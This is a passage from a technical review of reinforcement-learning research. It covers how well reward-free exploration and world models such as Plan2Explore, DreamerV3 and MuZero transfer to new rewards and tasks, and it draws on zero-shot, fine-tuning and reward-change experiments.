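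A low score can have causes other than missing dynamics in the world model. In the Control Suite, the walker's reward for walking equals its reward for standing multiplied by a factor of at most 1. A policy that scores 911 at walking would therefore score at least 911 at standing, yet the policy trained to stand scored 331. Dreamer, which had rewards, reached only 656 at standing. Since the same kind of exploration was enough for good walking, the cause was probably the reward predictor, policy training or variation between runs. Such variation can be large with three seeds. For example, Dreamer scored 919 on the easy reacher task in a run of 1.15 million steps and 544 in the longer test.

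The few-shot test covered eight tasks and gave the agent 1,000 exploratory episodes followed by up to 150 task episodes. Plan2Explore averaged 644, while a Dreamer agent that had the reward throughout all 1,150 episodes averaged 700. Plan2Explore therefore reached 92% of Dreamer's score after spending 87% of its experience without a task. Its zero-shot average on the same tasks was 637 after 3,500 exploratory episodes, so 150 task episodes helped about as much as 2,500 more exploratory ones. Sekar and colleagues didn't train an agent from scratch for only 150 episodes, which would have shown more directly how much exploration reduced the need for task experience. An agent that explored at random averaged 155 after the same task experience, so reward-free data helped much more when the agent had sought out unfamiliar situations.

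### The cheetah that had only run forward

In the 20-task comparison, Dreamer always trained and tested on the same reward. Sekar and colleagues used the cheetah to find out what happens when a reward-trained agent has to change tasks. They trained Dreamer to run forward and let it collect data only for that purpose. Then they tested its zero-shot performance on running backward, flipping forward and flipping backward. The rewards for the new tasks were

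$$r_{\text{back}} = \max\left(0, \min\left(\frac{v_b}{10}, 1\right)\right), \qquad r_{\text{flip}} = \max\left(0, \min\left(\frac{\omega}{5}, 1\right)\right)$$

where $v_b$ is the backward speed in metres per second and $\omega$ is the speed of rotation in radians per second, measured in the direction of the required flip.

Dreamer ran forward well but failed at all three new tasks, doing about as well as an agent trained on random data. Plan2Explore did well on all four tasks and outperformed Dreamer on the three new ones. Dreamer's failure at running backward is the most surprising, since the task uses the same body and ground and only reverses the rewarded direction.

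This is the cleanest kind of test of whether reward-free models transfer, because only the reward changed. It is also a favourable one, because each new reward depends on a single speed and a cheetah seeking novelty is likely to tumble and move in both directions. None of the tasks requires the agent to handle an object or complete several stages in order, so an agent could pass this test without having collected useful data for a task like opening a drawer.

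### Was it the data or the reward training?

Dreamer's data was mostly forward running, and its reward-prediction loss had helped shape its latent state, whereas Plan2Explore had broader data and no task reward during exploration. Both agents had a decoder, so the experiment didn't compare image reconstruction with a decision-focused latent state like MuZero's. Dreamer failed even though its latent state had to hold enough information to reconstruct images of the cheetah.

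The failure has several possible causes. The latent dynamics may have been wrong for fast backward movement because the data hardly covered it. The new reward predictor may have lacked examples of high reward. If the cheetah had never moved backward faster than half a metre per second, no stored step would have had a label above 0.05, and the predictor would have had to extrapolate to faster movement. Training on the forward reward may also have left the latent state poorly suited to the new tasks.

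Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data*, ran a similar test without a world model. They relabelled fixed sets of experience with a new reward and trained TD3, a standard model-free algorithm, on each set. TD3 failed to learn to run backward using data from a cheetah that had learned to run forward, but succeeded using data from reward-free exploration. Because the same algorithm started from scratch each time, the difference must have come from the data.

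They found the same pattern with the walker. Across standing, walking, running and flipping, reward-free data gave scores 106% higher on average than data from an agent trained to stand. A small share of exploratory episodes was often enough. When Yarats and colleagues mixed exploratory and task-directed episodes, keeping the total at 1,000, TD3 did nearly as well on the new tasks with 25% exploratory episodes as with 100%. Adding an exploration bonus to the original task reward was less reliable. The resulting data transferred from standing to walking but not from running forward to running backward. Yarats and colleagues suggest that this is because a walker has to stand to walk, whereas running forward and running backward take the cheetah through very different states.

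Recent work on robot policies gives similar evidence for world models. *Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) compares two training sets that share 200 expert demonstrations. One set adds 1,000 episodes from an early, more varied version of a policy, and the other adds 1,000 from the final, narrower version. Both sets used the same frozen image encoder, so differences in representation could not affect the result. The latent dynamics model trained on the more varied episodes had smaller errors at every prediction horizon on both tasks. This is evidence only about prediction, and the theory in the previous section gives reason not to equate lower error with better control.

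Narrow data are therefore enough to explain the cheetah's failure, but reward training may have made it worse. One could test this directly by training two world models on the forward runner's data and letting the reward loss shape the latent state in only one of them. If both failed equally at running backward, reward training could not be the cause.

TD3 learned several new tasks from one reward-free dataset without a predictive model, so success after a reward swap does not show that learning the dynamics helped, though Plan2Explore's success is often read that way. *Investigating the role of model-based learning in exploration and transfer* (Walker, Vértes and colleagues, 2023) provides more direct evidence that the model helps. It compared model-based agents with controlled model-free baselines in the survival game Crafter, the simulated desk RoboDesk and Meta-World. The model-based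 agents transferred better, and removing components showed that the policy learned during exploration and the dynamics model both contributed.

### Repeating the test with newer agents

Later agents still have the problem seen in the cheetah experiment. Tamassia and colleagues found that a DreamerV3 agent trained on one goal mostly failed on a new one, even after they relabelled its stored data.

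In *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026) report the broadest test of reward-free exploration so far. They trained DreamerV3 with 24 different exploration rewards, including ensemble disagreement. During exploration, the task reward could train a separate predictor but could not change the world model. The exploration rewards affected the model only through the data the agent collected. So when two agents with the same architecture differ in zero-shot performance, the most likely cause is the difference in their data.

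After 1 million steps on 25 Control Suite tasks, with joint readings and similar measurements as input, many of the reward-free agents matched the score of an agent trained with rewards. Disagreement was among the best exploration rewards. This result is stronger than Plan2Explore's 81%, although the input was easier than images. The original finding therefore probably did not depend on the first Dreamer or on a lucky choice of tasks.

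Keller and colleagues also repeated the reward swap with the walker. They took world models from agents that had explored without a task reward and from one that had learned to stand, then trained new policies for standing, walking and running inside each model. Policies trained in the best reward-free models performed as well as, or nearly as well as, those of agents trained directly on the tasks. This held for both joint readings and images. Curiosity rewards, based on prediction error or model uncertainty, gave the largest gains over the stand-trained agent on walking and running.

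This is a smaller change of task than the cheetah's, because standing is part of both other tasks. The earlier confound also remains, since the stand-trained agent had narrower data and its reward loss shaped its model.

The study did vary the use of a decoder, which Sekar and colleagues had kept fixed. Two of the three model designs had no decoder. One predicted the encoder's features for the next observation, and the other matched its latent state to the features of the current observation. Curiosity worked particularly well with reconstruction when the inputs were images, but a model without a decoder could transfer just as strongly when they were joint readings. A reward-free model therefore doesn't always need to reconstruct its input, but these designs are not decision-focused either, so the comparison with MuZero's kind of latent state remains open.

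Several other recent systems train in the same order but do not repeat the reward swap. *InDRiVE* (2025) applies latent disagreement to simulated driving, but its zero-shot test runs the exploration policy in new towns without a new reward. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) describes a model that first learns to predict video from actions, then learns rewards and actions for a set of tasks from the dataset. Its policy then improves in imagination. The policy can start by imitating recorded behaviour for those tasks, a considerable advantage over an agent that receives only a new reward.

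Random data remain a poor basis for learning harder movements, even with a newer model. *Neural Motion Simulator* (2025) describes an attempt to train a policy for the cheetah's running task inside a model learned from randomized data. The model's predictions were stable for only about 100 steps, and the policy's score stalled at about 100. The short imagined episodes were part of the problem, since model-free algorithms also failed to learn the task in the original simulator when episodes ended after 100 steps. Dreamer's method of learning from short imagined trajectories avoids this problem, but it still needs data that cover the movements the task requires.

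### Where novelty leads the agent away from the task

Seeking novelty works well when the agent mainly needs to learn about its own body. But on a desk full of objects, an arm can move in many novel ways without touching anything. *SENSEI* (Sancaktar, Gumbsch and colleagues, 2025) ran Plan2Explore for 1 million steps on RoboDesk, which has a drawer, a sliding cabinet, buttons and blocks. The agent mostly stretched its arm. It occasionally solved a task by accident, for instance by pushing a block off the table, but it gained little experience with most of the objects.

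Sancaktar and colleagues had GPT-4 choose the more interesting image from each pair, trained a reward function on its choices, and combined that reward with disagreement to guide exploration. Their agent interacted more with most of the objects. They also let agents explore two dungeon games for 500,000 steps before learning to find a key and use it. Agents learned faster with the model from their method than from scratch, while the model from Plan2Explore did not consistently speed up learning. In these environments, a human-like idea of which tasks might come later helped reward-free exploration, but using one is a step away from preparing for every possible reward.

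In the kitchen experiments by Keller and colleagues, success varied widely across tasks involving objects. A simulated robot arm explored a kitchen with six tasks for 1 million steps. One exploration method, which rewards visits to unfamiliar states, led to a 100% success rate on the microwave task. None of the 24 methods solved the hinge-cabinet task, and only one had any success on the bottom-burner task, at 20%. The kitchen and the arm stayed the same throughout, so a dynamics shift did not cause these failures.

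Performance was also limited on Craftax, a version of Crafter in which the agent gathers resources and makes tools. After 5 million steps of exploration with image input, the best zero-shot agent reached 51% of the score of an agent trained with rewards. Many exploration methods that had beaten random actions on the Control Suite gave no advantage here. Scores rose as Keller and colleagues increased the number of policy updates in imagination from 5,000 to 50,000, but 500,000 updates brought no further improvement. They suggest that the model may predict familiar situations accurately but poorly represent the transitions needed for further progress. For example, an agent that has never made a pickaxe has no data on what it could do with one, and more training inside its model cannot provide that data.

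## Fine-tuning experiments: how much a pretrained model speeds up a new task

Fine-tuning studies give a pretrained agent a limited amount of extra time in the environment to learn a task it has never done, such as making a pickaxe. This is closer to practical use than a zero-shot test, because the owner of a robot arm can usually let it practise for a few hours.

### Twelve tasks with 100,000 frames each

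Early studies used different tasks, budgets and learning algorithms, which made their scores hard to compare. Laskin, Yarats and colleagues (2021) introduced a common procedure, the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark (*URLB*). An agent explores for 2 million frames without a task reward, then gets 100,000 frames to learn each task. The benchmark has three simulated bodies with four tasks each. A two-legged walker that moves in a vertical plane has to stand, walk, run or flip. A four-legged robot has to stand, walk, run or jump. A Jaco arm with six joints and a three-fingered hand has to reach one of four targets. Each score is a percentage of what a reference agent achieves after 2 million frames with the task's reward.

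Laskin and colleagues tried eight exploration methods with the same model-free learner (DrQ-v2 for image inputs), and none solved the benchmark. Researchers still use the procedure for model-free agents, for example in *SEMDICE* (2025).

*Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels* (Rajeswar, Mazzaglia and colleagues, 2022) ran the image version of the benchmark with DreamerV2. The comparison included Disagreement, the best of the earlier model-free methods. Plan2Explore had adapted Disagreement's exploration reward for world models.

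| Agent | Reward-free pretraining | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| DrQ-v2, model-free | No | 18% |
| DreamerV2 | No | 28% |
| Disagreement, model-free | Yes | 39% |
| Plan2Explore | Yes | 77% |
| Plan2Explore, with some networks reset | Yes | 83% |
| The same, with the Dyna-MPC planner | Yes | 89% |
| The same, with a different exploration reward | Yes | 94% |

Pretraining added 48 points to DreamerV2's score and 21 to that of DrQ-v2, a model-free agent, although the two explored with similar rewards. DrQ-v2's percentage uses a different reference agent, but this makes little difference, since dividing its scores by Dreamer's reference gives about 38%. Rajeswar and colleagues attribute the gap to what each agent can carry over to the new task. DrQ-v2's encoder, actor and critic all learn from the exploration reward, which disappears when the task begins, whereas the dynamics that Dreamer's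 world model learns stay the same. Consistent with this, longer pretraining helped Dreamer with every family of exploration methods they tried, but helped DrQ-v2 only slightly and only with some of them.

The 94% average includes some tasks on which the agent beat the reference agent. It scored 938 at making the walker flip, compared with the reference agent's 778, but only 642 at making the four-legged robot run, compared with 904. Its two weakest tasks relative to the reference were the two that involved running.

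### Which networks to keep

Plan2Explore's 77% came from an agent that carried over all its networks. Rajeswar and colleagues then tested which ones were worth keeping. Keeping the world model and fine-tuning it gave the largest gain. Results were consistently worse when they kept the critic, because it had learned to predict exploration rewards, which differ from task rewards in both scale and meaning, so they always reset it.

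A critic may transfer poorly even if it has learned from real tasks. *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) compares a critic pretrained on 64 robot tasks with a newly initialized one on unfamiliar scenes and objects. The pretrained critic gave a much higher success rate at first, but it lost its lead within one round of training and then fell behind. This may be because networks lose some of their ability to learn after long training.

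Keeping the pretrained actor helped on some tasks and hurt on others. The walker and the four-legged robot get rewards at nearly every step, and an actor that has learned to explore at least gets the body moving. Keeping it helped the walker slightly and the four-legged robot a great deal. The Jaco arm gets a reward only near its target. Its pretrained actor tended to swing the arm far from its starting position, and usually away from the target, so a new actor found the reward more easily. When Rajeswar and colleagues made the rewarded region smaller, keeping the old actor hurt more. They reset the actor only for Jaco, which requires knowing something about the reward. They also tested this rule on the same 12 tasks used for the scores in the table, so the gain from 77% to 83% may be somewhat overstated.

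The planner, Dyna-MPC, uses the world model both to train the actor and critic in imagination, as usual, and to choose each action by model predictive control. It considers 512 sequences of five actions, most of them drawn at random and a few proposed by the actor, and the critic estimates the reward beyond the fifth action. The planner averages the 64 best sequences, giving more weight to those with higher predicted returns, and draws new ones around that average, for 12 rounds in all. Planning raised the average score for all three bodies, so the actor alone had not made full use of the model.

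### Separating the model from the policy

DreamerV2 and DrQ-v2 differ in many ways besides the world model, so comparing them can't isolate the model's contribution. Walker and colleagues built two agents with mostly the same architecture. The model-based one was a variant of MuZero with an added loss for predicting the features of future observations. The model-free one had the same encoder and networks for predicting reward and value, but used Q-learning, which learns the value of each action directly.

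Both explored with random network distillation, in which the agent learns to predict the output of a fixed network with random weights and receives its prediction error as a reward. This error is high for unfamiliar images. The agent received no task reward, so the model was reward-free in the usual sense. Its latent state was still partly decision-focused, because MuZero's reward, value and policy losses used the exploration reward.

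Walker and colleagues then fine-tuned each pretrained agent with either model-based or model-free learning. They did this first in Crafter, whose 22 achievements range from collecting a drink to making tools. Crafter's score combines the success rates $s_i$, in percent, over all training episodes:

$$S = \exp\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln(1+s_i)\right) - 1$$

With only two achievements, an agent that managed each in half its episodes would score 50, while an agent that always managed the easy one and never the hard one would score 9. The formula favours breadth and also early success, because every episode counts towards the score. The reward in the right-hand column of the next table is closer to the number of achievements per episode at the end of training.

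| Pretraining | Fine-tuning | Crafter score | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-based | Model-based | 16.4 | 12.7 |
| Model-based | Model-free | 8.8 | 5.0 |
| Model-free | Model-based | 6.2 | 9.3 |
| Model-free | Model-free | 6.7 | 6.9 |
| None | Model-based | 4.4 | 8.5 |

The large gain appeared only when the agent could carry its dynamics model from pretraining to fine-tuning. Model-free pretraining does not produce such a model, and model-free fine-tuning does not use one. When both phases were model-based, the agent achieved 3.7 times the score of an agent trained from scratch but only 1.5 times the final reward. The agent trained from scratch had the lowest score, yet it ended with a higher reward than both agents that used model-free fine-tuning. Pretraining may have helped those agents reach some achievements earlier without making them better learners.

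To find out what transferred, Walker and colleagues took the fully model-based agent and reset more and more of it before fine-tuning. Resetting the networks that predict reward, value and policy from imagined states lowered performance a little. Resetting the dynamics model as well lowered it further. Performance dropped again when they reset the policy prior, which guides MuZero's search toward promising actions. Resetting the reward and value predictions for the current state made no visible difference, which fits the finding that an old critic is useless.

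So both the dynamics and the policy contributed, but it is less clear how much each did, because Walker and colleagues tested the policy prior only in agents that had already lost their dynamics model. They suggest that methods like Plan2Explore, which transfer only the model, might do better if they also transferred the policy. The Jaco results are a reason not to do this automatically. In Crafter, the agent had already unlocked achievements while exploring, so the policy it had learned suited the later task.

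After exploration, Keller and colleagues kept the world model and the stored experience but replaced the old policy with a new actor, and also started with a new critic and reward predictor. These networks first trained in imagination inside the frozen model, and then the whole agent learned from 500,000 steps in Craftax. The best combination of exploration reward and model design reached 15.8, compared with 5.9 for an agent trained from scratch for the same number of task steps. Its exploration reward multiplied novelty within the current episode by novelty over the agent's lifetime. An inherited policy can't explain the gain over training from scratch, but the stored experience may have contributed alongside the model.

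More training inside the frozen model did not always improve later fine-tuning. For the walker with image inputs, increasing it from 5,000 to 500,000 updates improved scores both zero-shot and after fine-tuning. In Craftax, more training made fine-tuning less effective. Keller and colleagues suggest that the policy had become too specialized to familiar situations.

### Familiar desks, new objects and altered bodies

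Walker and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained robot arm separately on nine RoboDesk tasks. Pretraining and fine-tuning used the same kinds of objects, although their positions varied. The fully model-based agent learned faster than one trained from scratch, but both ended with about the same success rate. The speed-up was clearest on harder tasks, such as lifting a ball or putting a block on a shelf, and small on easy ones, such as opening the drawer. Success at a task during exploration did not predict how much pretraining later helped with it, so the benefit probably didn't come from accidental practice.

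Meta-World was a harder test because the agents explored ten manipulation tasks without rewards, then had to learn five others with new objects and arrangements. The fully model-based agent did slightly better than an agent trained from scratch, but only for roughly the first 20 million of 85 million frames. The other pretrained agents did worse than the one trained from scratch. Walker and colleagues suspect that only knowledge of the arm's own movement carried over and that this was not enough.

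How much pretraining appears to help in these experiments depends heavily on when the researchers stop fine-tuning. Walker and colleagues would have reported a clear gain in success if they had ended the RoboDesk runs early. Laskin and colleagues' benchmark does stop early, at 100,000 frames, so its scores are evidence of faster learning but not of better final performance.

Altering the robot's body did less damage than replacing the objects. Rajeswar and colleagues pretrained their agent in the ordinary simulator, then fine-tuned it to walk under delays, motor noise and changed leg lengths. After 100,000 frames, it did better at every level of severity than an agent trained from scratch for the same number of frames. With the four-legged robot, at the easy and medium levels, it also beat a Dreamer agent that had trained for a million frames in the altered environment. At those two levels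 it did much better than an agent pretrained on random actions, so better exploration still helped after a moderate change in dynamics. But the test covered only walking with two robot bodies, and the agent could correct its model as it learned.

### How much of the old model survives

Rajeswar and colleagues updated their networks once every ten frames, or about 10,000 times during fine-tuning, so by the end the agent was using a different model from the one it started with. The results therefore don't show whether the pretrained model's predictions were right for the new task. Experiments that reset components have the same limitation. If performance falls after a reset, the pretrained weights were a better starting point than random ones, but their predictions may still have been wrong.

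Rajeswar and colleagues tested this by fitting a reward predictor to the exploration data, which broke the benchmark's rules, and then having the agent plan with the unchanged model. The results were generally weak. This zero-shot agent did better than DreamerV2 trained from scratch for 100,000 frames, but much worse than the same planner after fine-tuning. The planner was partly responsible for the weak results, since it planned only 15 steps ahead without a critic and usually did worse than a trained actor even after fine-tuning. That may be why these results look worse than Plan2Explore's original ones, which came from actors trained in imagination. But the planner was the same before and after fine-tuning, so its limits can't explain the improvement. The agent must have learned something new about the dynamics, the reward or both.

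Their other check measured how much fine-tuning had changed the model's dynamics. They took trajectories from an expert agent and compared the next latent states the model predicted before and after fine-tuning. The decoder stayed frozen so that the latent states kept their meaning. The original model tended to do worse relative to the fine-tuned one on tasks where the predictions had changed more, with a correlation of −0.62. This is a correlation across only 12 tasks, but it suggests that correcting the dynamics was an important part of the gain.

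Some of the fine-tuning time also goes into finding the reward. Agents that began fine-tuning with a ready-made reward predictor had little advantage on the walker and the four-legged robot, but a larger one on the Jaco arm, where rewards are sparse. A low fine-tuning score on a sparse-reward task may therefore mean that the agent spent too long searching for the reward, even if its dynamics model was good.

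Freezing the model gives a clearer test, because good performance then has to come from dynamics that the agent learned before it saw the task. *InDRiVE* freezes the encoder and latent dynamics of a driving model and trains a new reward predictor and policy on a small amount of task experience. *DreamSAC* (2026), whose model has physical symmetries built in, uses partial fine-tuning for its main results but adds a zero-shot test with the entire model frozen.

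Freezing the pretrained model can also hurt performance. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Guiding World Models with Non-Curated Data*, Zhao, Scannell and colleagues (2025) got the best results on one task with the four-legged robot by fine-tuning the whole model, and the encoder, decoder and latent dynamics all mattered. Updates may help even when the task stays the same. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) describes freezing the model partway through ordinary training, and concludes that continued updates can contribute to the final score.

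Fine-tuning the encoder can break the agent if the reward and value predictors that depend on it stay frozen. *Simulation Distillation* (2026) freezes the predictors trained in simulation and fine-tunes the dynamics model on a real robot. Fine-tuning the encoder too destroyed performance, because the frozen predictors then received latent states unlike those they were trained on.

### When the pretraining data are narrow

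A world model can also be pretrained on existing data, such as a company's robot recordings, instead of data an agent collects by exploring. Zhao and colleagues tested this with 60,000 recorded trajectories without reward labels, taken from six simulated bodies. They trained one large world model for the Control Suite and another for Meta-World, then fine-tuned them on 72 image-based tasks.

The Control Suite data came from curious agents, and pretraining alone could help there, as it did when the walker learned to run. The Meta-World data came from noisy versions of agents trained on its tasks. This data was narrower, and simply fine-tuning the model did not work well. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the pretraining data and the agent's early experience. Early in training, the agent rarely gets near the goal of a hard task, so the model trains on repetitive failures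 and loses what it had learned from the pretraining data. The imagined trajectories also start from those failures, so the policy rarely practises the useful parts of the task.

Their remedy reuses the recordings during fine-tuning. The agent retrieves trajectories whose first image resembles that of its own task and mixes them into the model's training data. It also trains a policy to imitate these trajectories and lets this policy act for random stretches of some episodes. With 150,000 steps per task, the full method reached a 75% success rate on Meta-World, against 36% for DreamerV3 trained from scratch. On the Control Suite tasks, it averaged 618 points, against DreamerV3's 321. DreamerV3 came closer with more steps, reaching 66% on Meta-World after a million and 542 points on the Control Suite after 500,000.

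The Meta-World result is weak evidence for transfer to new rewards. The recordings had no reward labels, but they included attempts at all 50 test tasks by agents trained with rewards. The imitation policy could copy parts of a solution, which would help even if the world model contributed little.

### What the pretraining costs

Fine-tuning scores usually don't count the pretraining steps. In Laskin and colleagues' benchmark, a pretrained agent that learns one task uses 2.1 million frames including pretraining, slightly more than the reference agent. Pretraining saves frames when it is reused across tasks, since learning all four tasks for one body takes 2.4 million frames with shared pretraining, compared with 8 million if the reference agent trains on each task separately.

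In Crafter the imbalance was far greater. Walker and colleagues pretrained for 150 million steps and fine-tuned for 1 million, while the agent trained from scratch got only the 1 million. They set no limit on exploration because they wanted to compare model-based with model-free transfer, not to save data. Their best agent scored 16.4, and they cite a score of 14.5 for DreamerV3, which trained for only 1 million steps, without pretraining. Both scores have an uncertainty of about 1.5 points. A better learning algorithm therefore gave most of the benefit that their MuZero variant got from 150 million steps of exploration.

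The best agent in Keller and colleagues' Craftax experiment came closer to saving as many steps as its pretraining used. After 500,000 steps of fine-tuning, it reached a level that an agent trained from scratch needed about 3.1 million steps to match. Its exploration took another 5 million steps, so it used 5.5 million steps for a single task, compared with 3.1 million from scratch. If pretraining saved as many steps on a second task, the pretrained agent would need 6 million steps for both, compared with 6.2 million from scratch.

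## Models trained on one reward and tested on another

Fine-tuning can hide what a world model initially lacked. Experiments that train a model under one reward and then test it with a different policy or reward provide more direct evidence. Several of them used MuZero, a decision-focused model.

### How MuZero trains its model

MuZero's encoder turns the observations so far into a latent state $z^0$. A dynamics network takes a latent state and an action and outputs the next latent state and a reward. A third network outputs a policy and a value for any latent state. To train all three, MuZero picks a moment $t$ in a stored episode, encodes the observations up to that point and applies the dynamics network $K$ times, using the actions that the agent actually took. Schrittwieser and colleagues used $K = 5$. The loss compares the outputs at each step with targets from the same episode:

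$$\mathcal{L}_t(\theta) = \sum_{k=0}^{K} \left[\ell^r(u_{t+k}, \hat r^k) + \ell^v(y_{t+k}, \hat v^k) + \ell^p(\pi_{t+k}, \hat p^k)\right] + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Here $\hat r^k$, $\hat v^k$ and $\hat p^k$ are the predicted reward, value and policy after $k$ steps, and the last term discourages large network weights $\theta$. The reward target $u$ is the reward the agent received. In Atari games, the value target $y$ is the sum of the next few rewards and the tree search's estimate of what follows. The policy target $\pi$ records how often the search tried each action.

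No term in the loss compares a predicted latent state with the image the agent saw at that step. Later images influence the loss only indirectly, because the search starts from them when it computes the value and policy targets, and that search optimizes for the training reward.

Training on one reward can still be enough to learn a good latent state. In *Visualizing MuZero Models*, De Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021) trained MuZero on Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. The true state consists of the car's position and speed. A plot of the latent states showed that the encoder had largely recovered this two-dimensional space, although it had stretched some parts and compressed others. Both quantities matter for climbing the hill, so the model could leave out little of the state.

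They also found that when the dynamics network predicted several steps ahead, its latent states lay in a different region from those the encoder produced for the same moments. Nothing in the loss keeps the two sets of states close together. A new reward predictor fitted only to encoded images would probably get unfamiliar inputs as soon as the agent planned ahead.

### When the policy changes but the reward does not

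The most thorough tests of MuZero's model are those of He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, a paper they revised in 2024. They trained 30 agents each on Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and Lunar Lander, where it lands a spacecraft. They trained another 20 on the Atari game Breakout. Then they compared the rewards that the model predicted for a sequence of $h$ actions with the rewards that the environment would really give:

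$$\left|\sum_{k=0}^{h-1} \gamma^k r_{t+k} - \sum_{k=0}^{h-1} \gamma^k \hat r^k\right|$$

For the policy that collected the training data, this value error was close to zero over short horizons and grew steadily over longer ones. The longest horizons, ten steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and five in Breakout, matched those used in training. The model was therefore not fully value equivalent even for its own agent's behaviour.

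The less likely the agent was to choose a sequence of actions, the worse the model predicted its value. He and colleagues tested this by evaluating every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole, and of four in the other two environments, from states the agent visited. They also used models saved early in training to evaluate the same agent's later policies. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander the errors were large, so a longer search in the early model would not have revealed how good the later policy was. The effect was weaker in Breakout, possibly because five steps are too few for the policies' rewards to differ much.

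To see how these errors affected planning, He and colleagues removed parts of MuZero that can compensate for a poor model. They replaced the value network, which normally estimates the reward beyond the end of each simulated branch, with random play inside the model. In one version they also removed the policy prior, which steers the search towards actions the agent usually takes, and gave every action equal weight. Without the prior, the search worked to some extent in Cart Pole, but much less well than the same search with the true dynamics. It failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout.

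Planning with the prior outperformed the prior alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but the gains were small compared with those from planning with the true dynamics. In Breakout, planning never beat the prior. Measurements in Cart Pole suggest that the prior helps partly by keeping the search on action sequences for which the model's errors are smaller.

All these tests used the original reward, so they are only indirect evidence about retargeting. They may still apply to a new reward, which usually requires a different policy, because the old prior would steer the search towards the old goal. Until the agent had learned a new prior, it would have to search without one, which failed in two of the three environments. If MuZero's model can't support such a search for the reward it was trained on, it seems unlikely to do better with another.

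This argument is weaker than it looks, because value error doesn't distinguish errors in the dynamics from errors in the reward prediction. A value may be wrong because of the reward output even when the latent state is correct, and retargeting would replace that output anyway. A model can also predict values accurately from an incorrect latent state. Cart Pole gives a reward of 1 for every step that the pole stays up, so a model that slightly misplaced the cart in the middle of the track might show no value error, yet fail badly if the new reward depended on the cart's position.

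He and colleagues also left comparison with a reward-free model to future work. Any learned model is likely to be worse at predicting actions that are rare in its data, so one trained to reconstruct images might have failed the same tests. They guess that reconstruction would generalize better from small amounts of data, because it gives the network more to learn from.

### When one of two known goals loses its value

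Three years earlier, *The LoCA Regret* (van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues, 2020) had directly tested MuZero with a changed reward. It added a second goal to Mountain Car, so that reaching the top of the hill gave a reward of 4 and coming to rest at the bottom gave 2. Once MuZero had learned this task, the reward at the top was lowered to 1, with the dynamics unchanged. This made the bottom the better goal from most starting points.

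The agent first practised only near the top, where it could discover the lower reward but couldn't reach the bottom. Then it trained from starting points all over the environment, and van Seijen and colleagues measured how long it took to switch goals. Their measure, regret, is the share of test runs in which the agent failed to reach the bottom in time, summed over the training steps. An agent with a perfect model and planner would have a regret of zero, because it could work out the new best policy before this last stage began.

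MuZero's regret was about 2,200 steps with its best settings, compared with 7,300 for Sarsa, a model-free method. Without training on the old reward, their regrets were 15,200 and 12,600. Earlier training therefore reduced MuZero's regret by 85% and Sarsa's by 42%, which suggests that much of what MuZero had learned was reusable. MuZero still fell well short of ideal performance on a very simple task.

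The remaining regret can have causes other than the latent dynamics. Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, partly blame MuZero's value network, which learns only from states that the agent visits. While the agent practises near the top of the hill, the network's value estimates elsewhere still reflect the old reward.

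They gave a similar test to DreamerV2 and to PlaNet, an agent that plans with a latent world model and has no actor network. The agents used camera images to move the tip of a simulated two-joint arm to one of two targets. After the reward at one target fell, the agents could practise only around that target. Neither agent learned to prefer the other target.

Wan and colleagues traced the failure to the agent's stored experience. When the agent kept all of it, most of the records still contained the old reward for the first target, so the reward predictor kept overestimating that reward. Clearing the old records corrected the prediction for the first target but made the predictor forget the rewards everywhere else.

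Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023), in *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*, addressed the problem by changing only which data the replay buffer kept. Whenever the agent recorded a new state, they removed the oldest similar state and its old reward label if the buffer already held enough similar states, while keeping data from other parts of the environment. At the first target, where the true reward was now 1, DreamerV2 predicted about 1 with this method, compared with about 2.5 with an ordinary large buffer. Both DreamerV2 and PlaNet came close to the best possible score with the new method.

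Reward helped shape the latent states of both agents, so training on reward doesn't in itself prevent a world model from being useful when the reward changes. But both targets had been rewarded from the beginning, which encouraged the model to represent both. Transfer to a goal that was never rewarded during training is a harder test.

### When the goal moves somewhere new

Tamassia and colleagues ran that harder test in August 2026. They trained DreamerV3 in five simulated environments, each with a single fixed goal. MiniGrid-Small and MiniGrid-Large are grids of four rooms seen from above. MiniWorld-Small and MiniWorld-Large are three-dimensional versions in which the agent has only a first-person view. In these four environments, the training goal was at the centre of the top-right room and the new goal was at the centre of the bottom-left room. In the fifth, the puzzle game Sokoban, the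 agent had to push three boxes to new target squares. Every environment gave a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise.

For each new goal, they tried to adapt DreamerV3 by relabelling rewards and training in imagination, as in Plan2Explore's zero-shot tests. They also replaced the predictor of whether an episode is over, since reaching the goal ends the episode. In one version they froze the rest of the world model, and in another they kept training it on the relabelled data. DreamerV3 adapted in one of the ten combinations of version and environment, which was MiniGrid-Small with the world model unfrozen.

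They compared it with variants of DreamerV3 that predict the reward by way of a few symbolic properties, such as the agent's coordinates on the grid. From the latent state $(h_t, z_t)$, the model predicts a probability for each column $i$ and each row $j$. If the goal is at column $i_g$ and row $j_g$, the probability of getting the reward is

$$P(r_t = 1 \mid h_t, z_t) = P(i_t = i_g \mid h_t, z_t) \cdot P(j_t = j_g \mid h_t, z_t)$$

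If the model gives a probability of 0.9 to the goal's column and 0.8 to its row, the predicted chance of reward is 0.72. To move the goal, an engineer replaces $i_g$ and $j_g$ and reads two other entries from the same predictions, with no further training of the world model. DreamerV3 instead has to learn the new reward from relabelled examples, which may include few visits to the new goal if the agent has spent most of its time heading for the top-right room.

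The formula works only if the model's representation of "column 3" matches the real column 3. Tamassia and colleagues therefore trained some variants with the correct properties as labels at every step, some with labels only at certain places, and some with none. Without labels, the network can learn any coordinates that predict the old reward, so these variants had to learn the new reward from relabelled experience, as DreamerV3 did.

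| Agent | Source of the new reward | Environments in which it adapted |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3, world model frozen | Relabelled experience | 0 of 5 |
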